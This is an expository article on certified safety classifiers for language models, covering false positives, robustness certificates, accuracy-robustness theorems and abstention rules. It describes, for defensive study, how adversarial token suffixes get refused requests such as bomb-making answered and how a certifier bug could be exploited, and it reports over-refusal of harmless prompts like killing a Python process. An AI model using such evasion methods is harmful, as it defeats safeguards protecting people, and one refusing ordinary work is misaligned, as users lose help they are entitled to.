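# Robustness, Accuracy and False Positives in Certified Safety Classifiers

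## What a certified safety classifier promises, and how it comes to block harmless inputs

A safety filter is a classifier that labels the inputs or outputs of an AI system as harmful or benign. Developers use filters to screen what users ask a language model, what the model answers, or both. When the filter labels something harmful, the surrounding system blocks it or sends it elsewhere, for instance to a less capable model, and lets everything else through. Here, a benign input is one that the policy behind the filter permits.

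People who want forbidden content alter their requests until a safety classifier no longer recognises them, and even crude alterations can work. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that refuses a request for bomb-making instructions but answers it when a few words of gibberish are added to the end. Software can generate an endless supply of such strings. A certified safety classifier addresses this problem with a mathematical proof that no alteration of a stated kind and size can get a harmful input past it. Providing that proof tends to make the classifier block benign inputs or leave them undecided.

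*Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, refused to answer "How can I kill a Python process?" on the grounds that it could not assist with illegal or harmful activities. The question is about stopping a running program written in the Python programming language, and programmers ask it every day. The language model itself refused, with no separate filter involved, but a filter can make the same mistake.

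### Counting mistakes

Here, a positive is an input that the filter flags as harmful. A false positive is a benign input that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Clean accuracy is the share of all test inputs, harmful and benign, that the filter labels correctly when nobody has tampered with them. It combines false positives with missed harmful inputs and depends on the mix of inputs in the test set, so a filter can have good clean accuracy and still have a poor false-positive rate.

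*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models on questions like the Python one. It contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, most of them made by the smallest possible edit, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The paper attributes the refusals it observed to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models reacted to particular words and neglected the meaning of the prompt. Filters have since improved on this test. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% for its own guard model, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for its own, a difference of two prompts in 250. But filters can still be sensitive to particular words. *Safety Reconstructed*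 (2026) compared several guards on benign prompts seeded with phrases typical of attacks, and one of them, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such trigger word and 10.62% of those with three.

All these rates depend on how the prompts were labeled. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviews its own filter's false positives by hand and judges that a notable portion were prompts the benchmark should have marked as harmful. The reviewers had an interest in that conclusion, but a false-positive rate still measures disagreement with a written policy, and policies differ.

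### What a certificate says

A certificate needs a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker is assumed able to make. Write B(x) for everything an attacker could turn the input x into, and f for the classifier. In the notation of Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a certificate is a yes-or-no function with one property:

cert(x) = 1 implies f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

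For images, B(x) is usually a ball, the set of all pictures within some small distance r of the original. Text has no equally natural measure of a "small" change, which *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) lists among the obstacles to certifying language models. Kumar and colleagues measure changes by counting tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text. They let the attacker append up to a fixed number of tokens, insert them as one block anywhere in the prompt, or scatter them throughout. Even if the attacker can only append, the number of possible additions grows exponentially with their length, so a proof has to cover them all at once instead of checking each one.

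The filter receives only the input as sent, so it has to allow for any original the sender may have started from. If an attacker can insert tokens, the defender has to consider versions of the input with tokens deleted.

A certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If a filter flags the Python question and would flag every variant of it within the threat model, the wrong label can be certified.

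Testing a classifier with attacks cannot replace the proof. A successful attack finds an input that gets through, but a failed one doesn't show that no such input exists. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, make this complaint about the filters that guard commercial language models, whose safety claims rest on red-teaming, in which hired or automated attackers try to break them. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that there are models that lack the desired property but that an attack procedure still reports as "safe" with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

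### Sound, but incomplete

A certification method is sound if every guarantee it issues is true, and complete if it also certifies every input for which the guarantee holds. Practical methods for large networks are sound but incomplete, and this incompleteness causes much of the blocking of harmless inputs.

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, describe verification as a search over all the altered inputs in B(x) for the one where the correct label's score exceeds a rival label's by the smallest margin. If that margin is above zero for every rival, no attack within the threat model can succeed. Finding it exactly is NP-complete, which in practice means that the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact method had scaled beyond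 networks of about 100,000 activations, and Kezins and colleagues still describe exact solvers as intractable for deep transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Most methods therefore compute a lower bound, a number guaranteed not to exceed the true margin. If the true margin is 0.3, a method that returns 0.1 proves the input safe, but one that returns −0.1 proves nothing, even though the input is just as safe.

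An input may lack a certificate either because some alteration flips its label, or because none does but the method was too loose to prove it. The output alone does not show which is the case.

The field uses "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently. Li and colleagues count certifying a truly robust input as a true positive, so a robust input without a certificate is a false negative. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey, calls the same case a false alarm and a false positive. Neither use refers to flagging harmful inputs.

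Even when a certifier's mathematics is sound, a bug in its code can break the guarantee. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes such a bug in a published certifier. The certifier adds an extra output to the network, meaning "no certificate", which should score highest whenever the prediction is not robust. To compute that output, the program had to leave the winning class out of a comparison. It identified the winning class by its score, so it also left out any other class with the same score. An attacker could exploit this error to get around the guarantee.

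Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and has a certificate for, so it cannot exceed the classifier's clean accuracy. The gap between the two figures contains inputs that an attacker could flip and robust inputs that the method failed to certify, in proportions that are unknown unless someone also runs a complete verification method. For a safety filter, certified accuracy on harmful inputs is not a useful measure by itself, because a filter that flags everything scores 100%. Röttger and colleagues similarly note that a language model that refuses every prompt is perfectly harmless and completely useless.

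When a classifier cannot certify its prediction, it may abstain, meaning that it gives no label. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use of certificates: trust the prediction if it is certified, and otherwise abstain. Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier by its majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) abstains unless it can show, with high statistical confidence, that the winning label takes more than half the vote. An image benchmark can leave an input unlabelled, but a deployed system must still answer, refuse or reroute the user's request. If the operator blocks whatever the filter leaves undecided, a programmer's harmless question can go unanswered even though the filter never labelled it harmful. Whether the false-positive rate includes such cases depends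 on how abstentions are counted.

### Four places where caution enters

Caution can enter through the training, the decision rule, the method of proof or the threshold. The mechanisms differ, and so do the remedies.

**Training.** A developer can train the classifier to keep its label steady under the attacker's changes. The classifier then learns to ignore some differences between inputs, possibly including those that separate "kill a process" from "kill a person". The lost accuracy doesn't have to mean more false positives, since a less accurate classifier can also miss more harm, but training to resist attacks easily makes a classifier flag the words that attackers use. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports an extreme case, though for methods without certificates. StruQ, which trains language models to resist instructions planted in the text they read, left models refusing 70 to 71% of benign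 samples containing words such as "ignore" or "override". One refused sample was documentation beginning "To ignore whitespace differences in git diff". SecAlign, another such method, led to refusals of only 3.3 to 6.7% of ordinary samples with trigger words, but 45 to 65% of those that also used security terminology. The percentages are rough because the test had only 61 samples, but the difference between the two methods is large enough to suggest that the damage depends heavily on the training data.

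The filter can examine many altered copies of the input and act on the worst result. Kumar and colleagues' procedure, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, runs an ordinary filter on the prompt and on each shortened copy, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appended no more tokens than the procedure deletes, one of the copies is the original harmful prompt, so the procedure catches the altered prompt whenever the filter catches the original. The same rule can block harmless prompts. If we treat words as tokens, the shortened copies of the Python question include "How can I kill a Python", which sounds like a question about a snake, and "How can I kill a", which sounds more harmful. Even if the filter judges the full question correctly, it may flag one of these fragments, and the procedure then flags the question. Checking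 more copies creates more chances for this to happen. With Llama 2 as the underlying filter, Kumar and colleagues saw accuracy on safe prompts fall faster when they guarded against insertions anywhere in the text, which requires checking more copies, than when they guarded against suffixes alone.

**The method of proof** can fall short even when the classifier labels the Python question correctly and stably. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) attributes such failures to approximations in a single verifier that are too loose, or to training a model for one verification method and checking it with another. It proposes combining several verifiers, which can certify inputs that a single verifier misses without changing the classifier. These failures harm users only if the system requires a certificate before it lets a harmless input through. Erase-and-check does not require one, because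 it certifies that harmful prompts stay flagged and doesn't guarantee that harmless ones pass.

Most filters give each input a score between 0 and 1 and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the risk of missing harmful inputs but flags more harmless ones. Kezins and colleagues measured this tradeoff on 100 harmful and 100 benign texts from a toxicity dataset, using a filter built on BERT, a small language model. At its best-balanced threshold of 0.48, the filter missed 14 harmful texts and flagged 6 benign ones, giving 90% accuracy and 93% precision (the share of flagged inputs that are really harmful). At 0.13, low enough to catch every harmful text in the test, it flagged 59 benign ones, and accuracy fell to 70.5% and precision to 63%.

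Even the lowered threshold misses some harmful texts. Each filter gave scores of 0.070 or below, well under that threshold, to some of the 10,000 harmful records used to build the models of harm. How many more benign texts a lower threshold flags depends on how well the classifier separates them from harmful ones. A filter built on the larger Llama-3.1-8B caught all 100 harmful texts at its best-balanced threshold and flagged only 3 benign ones, so that threshold did not need to be lowered.

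An operator can reverse a threshold setting in a minute, but recovering accuracy lost in training requires new training. The false-positive rate alone does not show whether a classifier blocks harmless inputs because of its threshold or because of lost accuracy.

### The classifier as a specification

So far the filter has been a guard standing next to a system. It can also serve as the definition of what the system is supposed to do. Formal verification proves that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of acceptable behaviour, and for many things people care about nobody can write one. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a self-driving car that must brake at a stop sign. Stating this as a condition on pixels would mean describing every stop sign in every position and light, and anyone who could do that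 would not need machine learning. So they train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and verify the driving network, f, against a simple rule:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

They call g a specification network. Harm is like stop signs in this respect, only more so. The analogous rule for a language model would be that the system may produce only outputs the classifier accepts.

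Once the classifier has this role, its errors change what the theorem guarantees. A false positive in an ordinary filter blocks one answer for one user, but in a specification it forbids that answer to every system that satisfies the rule. Suppose g rejects any text that tells the reader to use the "kill" command, which is the correct answer to the Python question. A system that provably satisfies the rule can then never give that answer, even though the proof is valid. False negatives are more dangerous. If g accepts some harmful text, a system may produce that text and still satisfy the rule, and the proof will not reveal the problem. In both cases the theorem holds for g, but how well it applies to actual harm depends on how accurate g is.

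An over-cautious classifier therefore preserves the safety half of the guarantee but reduces permissiveness, the amount of acceptable behaviour that the specification allows. The same is true of the stop-sign rule, although there the classifier appears in the rule's condition. If g detects a sign that isn't there, the rule requires needless braking, but if g misses a real sign, the rule requires nothing, so a car that drives straight through still meets its specification.

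Xie and colleagues say the approach depends on adequate specification networks. They advise training g on different data from the system under test, and preferably with a different architecture, because if both networks had the same blind spot, their outputs would agree and the system would pass. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks.

Kezins and colleagues instead define harm geometrically, as a region enclosing a filter's internal representations of known harmful prompts. A definition learned this way can miss many harmful prompts. For the filter built on Llama-3.1-8B, a single box drawn around 9,900 harmful examples contained only 23% of the harmful examples held back for testing. The certificate also did not cover kinds of harm missing from the original 9,900 examples, such as help with weapons or self-harm.

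## Proofs that robustness can cost accuracy, and proofs that it need not

Training a classifier to resist attacks usually lowers its clean accuracy. If poor training methods cause that loss, certified filters should block fewer benign inputs as the methods improve, but if the task itself causes it, some of those false positives will remain. Theorists have proved that the loss is unavoidable in some settings and avoidable in others. Most of these proofs are about data like images, where an input is a list of numbers and the attacker may change every number by up to a small amount ε.

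### One strong clue and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known proof that robustness can reduce accuracy, using a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature is strong: it equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, so each is only slight evidence of the label. If +1 means harmful, we can think of the strong feature as what a prompt asks for and the weak features as its individual words, each a little more common in harmful prompts than in benign ones.

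With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is centred 0.03 to the correct side of zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign more than 99% of the time. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier that uses only the average is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

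An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can shift each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. The average is then centred 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, and the averaging classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

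Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes this conflict. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input, is at most

p / (1 − p) × δ.

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

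The proof rests on two kinds of input that look the same to the classifier. The first is a harmful input whose strong feature is correctly +1 and whose weak features the attacker has shifted to lean negative. The second is an untouched benign input whose strong feature is wrongly +1 and whose weak features lean negative. Because the classifier cannot tell them apart, it gets the attacked inputs right at the same rate, e, as it gets the untouched ones wrong. Untouched inputs with a wrong strong feature make up a share 1 − p of the data, and the total error is at most δ, so e is at most δ/(1 − p). Inputs with a correct strong feature make up a share p, and under attack the classifier gets a fraction e of them right, which adds at most pδ/(1 − p) to robust accuracy. Each point of robust accuracy gained on the remaining inputs would use up more of the allowed error, so the bound still holds.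 For 99% clean accuracy and p = 0.95, e is at most 0.01/0.05 = 20%, so robust accuracy is at most 95% of 20%, or 19%.

Used as a filter, the averaging classifier in this example would flag about one benign input in 700, and the robust classifier would flag one in 20. More training data would not help, because the theorem also covers the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible given full knowledge of the distribution. Robustness reduces accuracy here only because the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. If the part of an input that the attacker cannot change fully determined the label, robustness would not reduce accuracy in this example.

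Ordinary training can fail to find the robust classifier even when it exists. In a version of the same task, Tsipras and colleagues show that a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reaches more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Training it against the attacker gives p for both clean and robust accuracy. They looked for the same mechanism in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while robust training used a small number of strongly related ones. When they used ordinary training on only the most strongly related pixels and then added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

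### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a way of accounting for this cost in any two-class classifier:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its label changes, so an attacker can push them across. Certified accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the sum of these two errors.

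The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't by itself imply a trade-off. A trade-off arises when reducing one term increases the other, and Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme case. Inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" (a filter that blocks everything, if positive means harmful) has 50% natural error and no boundary error. Its robust error is therefore 50%, the best possible in this example.

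Their training method, TRADES, adds a penalty for any difference between the classifier's output on an input and its output on the worst altered copy. A parameter sets the size of this penalty. In the stripes example, a very small penalty leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very large one leads to the classifier that always answers "positive".

This way of counting errors treats a missed harmful input and a blocked benign one as equally bad, and it assumes that attackers tamper with both. But few people have a reason to disguise a benign request as a harmful one, and certificates like erase-and-check's cover only harmful inputs.

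### Inputs without a definite label

In the stripes example every point has one correct label. Real inputs are sometimes ambiguous, and Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that ambiguity limits what any certified classifier can achieve. They give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the error rate of the Bayes classifier, the part of the error that no classifier can remove:

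Bayes error = average over inputs x of (1 − probability of the likeliest label for x).

Suppose reviewers would split evenly over one prompt in ten and agree on the rest. The best possible classifier is wrong on half of the ambiguous prompts, so the Bayes error is 5%. Zhang and Sun count a classifier as robust at an input only if it correctly labels everything that can occur near that input. An ambiguous prompt is sometimes harmful and sometimes benign, so any label is sometimes wrong and every ambiguous prompt counts as a failure. The robust error is therefore at least 10%, and with two classes it is always at least twice the Bayes error. Inputs close to an ambiguous one also fail, so the robust error grows with the size of the attack.

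Robust training also adds ambiguity. Requiring a stable label around each example amounts to spreading that label over every point the attacker can reach. Near the border between two classes, the spread labels overlap, so points that had one clear label now have two competing ones. Zhang and Sun prove that this spreading can never reduce the Bayes error, because a classifier that must choose one label for a mixture of neighbouring points cannot do better than one that chooses the best label for each point separately.

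On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%. The best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which would leave little room for improvement. The 67.49% limit is less certain than the theorems behind it. Benchmarks normally check only that every altered copy gets the original's label, and Zhang and Sun acknowledge that accuracy measured this way can exceed the limits from their stricter definition, so they derive a separate limit for the usual measure. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs either, so they estimated it by treating each example as a small cloud of probability and adding up the clouds, which can overlap where the photographs themselves do not.

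*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies classifiers that must keep their label under most alterations of an input rather than all. The Bayes error still limits their accuracy, but less strictly, because it acts only through a much smaller neighbourhood around each input.

### Classes that are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for the same photographs. They call a set of classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and they prove that for such classes there is always a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to every change of size r.

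Their classifier picks the class nearest to the input. An untouched input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attacker who moves it by at most r leaves it within r of its own class and at least r from the others, so its own class is still the nearest. (A gap of exactly 2r allows a tie halfway between two classes, so the gap has to be slightly larger.) The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the classes.

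Yang and colleagues then measured the gaps in four image datasets. In the table, distance is the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Usual attack size ε | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
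| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Once a few duplicated or very noisy images are removed from the last two collections, every gap is more than twice the attack size, as the theorem requires. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification and attribute it to current training methods. The robustly trained networks in their experiments did much worse on new images than on their training images. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this difference.

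Yang and colleagues measured only the images in these datasets, but the theorem depends on the distance to every possible cat or dog, which a finite sample can't establish. They accept this and argue that if very close pairs exist outside the datasets, such pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets. I find this a convincing answer to the claim that CIFAR-10 itself forces a large loss in accuracy, but a weaker prediction of what a trained network can achieve.

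### Robustness can require more examples

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. They choose the width of the clouds so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. Learning a classifier with 1% robust error against an attack of fixed size requires a number of examples that grows in proportion to √d.

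They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. If the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is almost 50%, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. That suggests the scale of the extra data needed, but it isn't an estimate for real photographs, since the constants are unknown and photographs are not round clouds.

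The number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on how the data is distributed. In a second model of the data, every feature is either +1 or −1, roughly like the black and white pixels of a scanned digit. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs no more examples than ordinary learning, because the rounding undoes any small change the attacker makes.

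Which examples the learner sees also matters. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example with two classes that a straight line can separate. Any line through the gap is perfectly accurate, but if the gap is only just wide enough for the attack, only one line is robust, and finding it requires examples from the edges of both classes. For a filter, those would be benign prompts that are almost harmful and harmful prompts that are almost benign. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and it stresses the amount of training data.

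### How far the boundary has to move

The most recent of these results measures the cost as a distance between classifiers. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier that, out of all possible classifiers, makes the fewest errors under attack. They prove that within any bounded region, the distance between the two is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Both rates are the best possible.

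The theorem requires one class to become steadily more common than the other as we move away from the boundary between them. If the robust classifier's boundary were too far from this one, the classifier would mislabel a region where one class clearly dominates. Relabelling a ball inside that region would then reduce the error under attack, which contradicts the assumption that the classifier already had the lowest such error.

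This is reassuring for small attacks on data with few dimensions. But in the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image and an attack of 0.031, the product of dimension and attack size is about 95, while pixel values range from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is tiny, the bound does not restrict the boundary at all. Morris and colleagues also extend the result to finite data, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, it is at least around 10¹⁵.

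### Why the proofs do not contradict each other

The results disagree mostly because they assume different attack sizes relative to the distance between the classes. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker can move every weak feature by 2η, which is the distance between the two class averages. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can cover at most half of the gap between the closest members of different classes. They point out that the earlier task breaks this assumption, since normal distributions have unbounded tails and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. They also note that the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the gaps between classes.

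But an accurate and robust classifier can exist even when the classes overlap slightly. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem by Pal and colleagues that allows some overlap. If all but a share δ of each class lies in its own compact region, and at most a share γ of any class lies within 2ε of another class's region, then a classifier exists with robust error of at most δ + γ.

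The proof of the result by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, however complex. Morris and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe it as a result about linear classifiers and to suggest that richer classifiers escape it. The two results differ because one concerns how far the boundary moves and the other concerns the error rate. A bound on distance limits the error rate only if few inputs lie near the boundary. In the task with one strong feature, nearly all inputs lie within 2η of the averaging classifier's boundary, so moving that boundary by a distance of order ε can change almost every label. The task also falls outside the theorem's assumptions because the strong feature takes only two values.

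Tsipras and colleagues' proof on an invented distribution refutes the general claim that enough data and computing power always give both accuracy and robustness. It does not show how much accuracy a particular filter will lose. The 19% follows from p = 0.95, a value that they call fairly arbitrary. Applying the result to real data would require showing that an attacker can reverse the useful clues there. Likewise, the positive theorems apply to real data only as far as someone has checked the separation. Tsipras and colleagues add that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, trained models may rely on fragile clues and lose accuracy when robust training removes them.

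### Prompts that differ by one word

In text, the classes are often not far enough apart, and this is easy to check. The theorem of Yang and colleagues works for any measure of distance, including the number of words changed. Without "Python", the programmer's question becomes "How can I kill a process?", which is one word away from "How can I kill a person?" If the threat model allows an attacker to replace one word, each question is a possible alteration of the other. A filter that labels both correctly therefore cannot have a certificate for either. A filter with a certificate for the harmful question must flag the harmless one, however well it is trained.

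An attack on an image within the usual limits does not change what the image shows, but replacing one word can change what a text asks for. Other one-word changes are unimportant, and Zhang and Sun mention spam filters that stop recognising an email when a single unimportant word is removed. Counting the changed words does not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

Many certificates for text therefore cover only additions, on the theory that the harmful request is still there. This helps, but additions can change the meaning too. If a filter flags "How can I kill a person?" with a certificate against four added words, it must also flag the harmless question "How can I kill a person in a video game?"

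In general, if a filter has certificates for a set of harmful prompts, every benign prompt that an attacker could have produced from one of them is a false positive. So

false-positive rate ≥ share of benign prompts that lie in B(h) for some certified harmful prompt h,

where B(h) is, as before, everything the attacker could turn h into. This needs no assumption about distributions, and neither more data nor a larger model can lower it. The developer can lower it only by narrowing the threat model or by giving up some certificates.

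Measuring distance in a neural network's internal representation doesn't remove this limit. Emmanouilidis and colleagues certify a classifier that works on the output of a pretrained encoder, a network that turns inputs into lists of numbers. An encoder might well place the process question far from the person question. But to turn the certificate into one about the original input, they need a bound on how far the representation can move when the input changes slightly. If changing one word moves the representation from one class to the other, no certificate for the harmful question can cover even a one-word change.

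How much this matters in practice depends on how many benign prompts are harmful prompts plus a few words. The theorems don't give that number, and it will differ between a general chatbot and a service for novelists or security engineers. Ambiguous prompts add to the loss of accuracy if a filter has to keep its label on them, because two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a question about lock-picking is harmful, and making the filter more robust won't settle which of them is right.

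## Declining to decide: the theory of abstention and how to count it

A filter can abstain on the question about lock-picking instead of labeling it, and leave the prompt to a human reviewer, a second check or a default rule. Abstaining has drawbacks too, and researchers worked out when it is better than labeling long before anyone built a language model.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some of them badly printed or worn. He gave a weight to each possible outcome and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. In the simplest version, a correct label costs 0, a wrong label costs 1, and an abstention costs c, a number between 0 and 1. If the likeliest label for an input has probability p, giving that label costs 1 − p on average. The classifier should therefore abstain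 whenever

p ≤ 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, a filter should flag a prompt if the probability of harm is above 0.8, pass it if the probability is below 0.2, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which uses the same value of c, points out that the classifier only needs to identify which of these ranges the probability falls in. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. With two labels, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining is never the best choice if c is above 0.5.

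Chow also looked for the rule that gives the lowest error rate at a given abstention rate. It is the same rule, because the best inputs to abstain on are the ones with the lowest p. A moderation team with time to review 6% of prompts should get the 6% that the filter is least sure about, and c is then the value that produces that share. In a second paper, from 1970, Chow related the error rate to the abstention rate. An input at the threshold has probability c of being mislabelled, so at c = 0.2 the reviewers look at about five extra prompts for each extra error they prevent.

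A safety filter's two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Suppose that passing a harmful prompt incurs a loss of 20, flagging a benign one a loss of 1, and abstaining a loss of 0.3. If the probability of harm is q, the expected losses from passing, flagging and abstaining are 20q, 1 − q and 0.3. Passing has the lowest expected loss when q is below 0.015, and flagging does when q is above 0.7. The filter should abstain in between, even on a prompt that is 95% likely to be benign. The loss from abstaining can also vary by input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), which would let an operator treat a delayed answer about a possible overdose as worse than a delayed answer about a film.

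Chow's rule is weak because it relies on exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to know in practice. A filter's score can be far from the true probability of harm. With c = 0.2, for example, the rule would pass the low-scoring harmful texts that Kezins and colleagues found. The 2018 paper describes an alternative that sets two thresholds directly from the classifier's measured trade-off between misses and false alarms. It also proposes a version that doesn't require known error costs, because the user limits the rates of abstention instead.

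### Risk and coverage

Machine-learning researchers now mostly study the problem as selective classification, which replaces the explicit cost with a threshold on confidence. In the description by Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, the system has a classifier, a score for how confident it is in each label, and a threshold below which it abstains. Two quantities then describe its performance:

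coverage = inputs answered ÷ all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ inputs answered.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) credit El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with results on classifiers that answer with perfect precision, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) with guarantees on the risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv also popularized using a neural network's probability for its chosen label as the confidence score.

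The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes abstention due to ambiguity, where the classifier cannot tell the labels apart in some region of inputs, from abstention due to novelty, where an input looks unlike anything in the training data. A missing certificate doesn't fit neatly into either category. The question about killing a Python process is unambiguous to any programmer and common in training data, but it can still lack a certificate because its wording is so close to that of a question about murder.

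### Certificates as a reject option

A certified classifier that withholds its label whenever it has no certificate is a selective classifier. Its confidence score is 1 if the certificate exists and 0 otherwise, which gives a single point on the risk-coverage curve. Methods that report the largest attack size they can certify give a graded score, which produces a whole curve.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the abstention into the network itself. No useful classifier can keep its label stable around every input, because an input right beside the boundary between two labels has neighbours on the other side. Leino and colleagues therefore add a "no certificate" output, written ⊥. They call a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs at most ε apart,

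the two labels are the same, or at least one of them is ⊥.

The network abstains in a strip of width at least ε between each pair of labels. To find out whether an input lies in the strip, it uses a number K for each label, which limits how fast that label's score can change as the input changes. If the network prefers label j, the score of the ⊥ output is

the largest value, over the other labels i, of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) × ε,

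where yᵢ is the score of label i. The added term allows for the rival's score rising and the winner's score falling as fast as possible. Suppose a filter scores a prompt 3.0 for "harmful" and 1.0 for "benign", and both values of K are 4. For ε = 0.2, the ⊥ score is 1.0 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6, so the label "harmful" wins and has a certificate. For ε = 0.3 the ⊥ score is 3.4 and the network abstains.

During training, Leino and colleagues always count ⊥ as a wrong answer, so the network learns to avoid it on the training data. They note that the trained network behaves the same as an ordinary network that returns its label only when a certifier can prove the label stable within ε/2. In Hendrickx and colleagues' terms, the separate certifier is a dependent rejector, which inspects the finished classifier's output. The ⊥ output is an integrated rejector, so the classifier and the rejector can adapt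 to each other in training.

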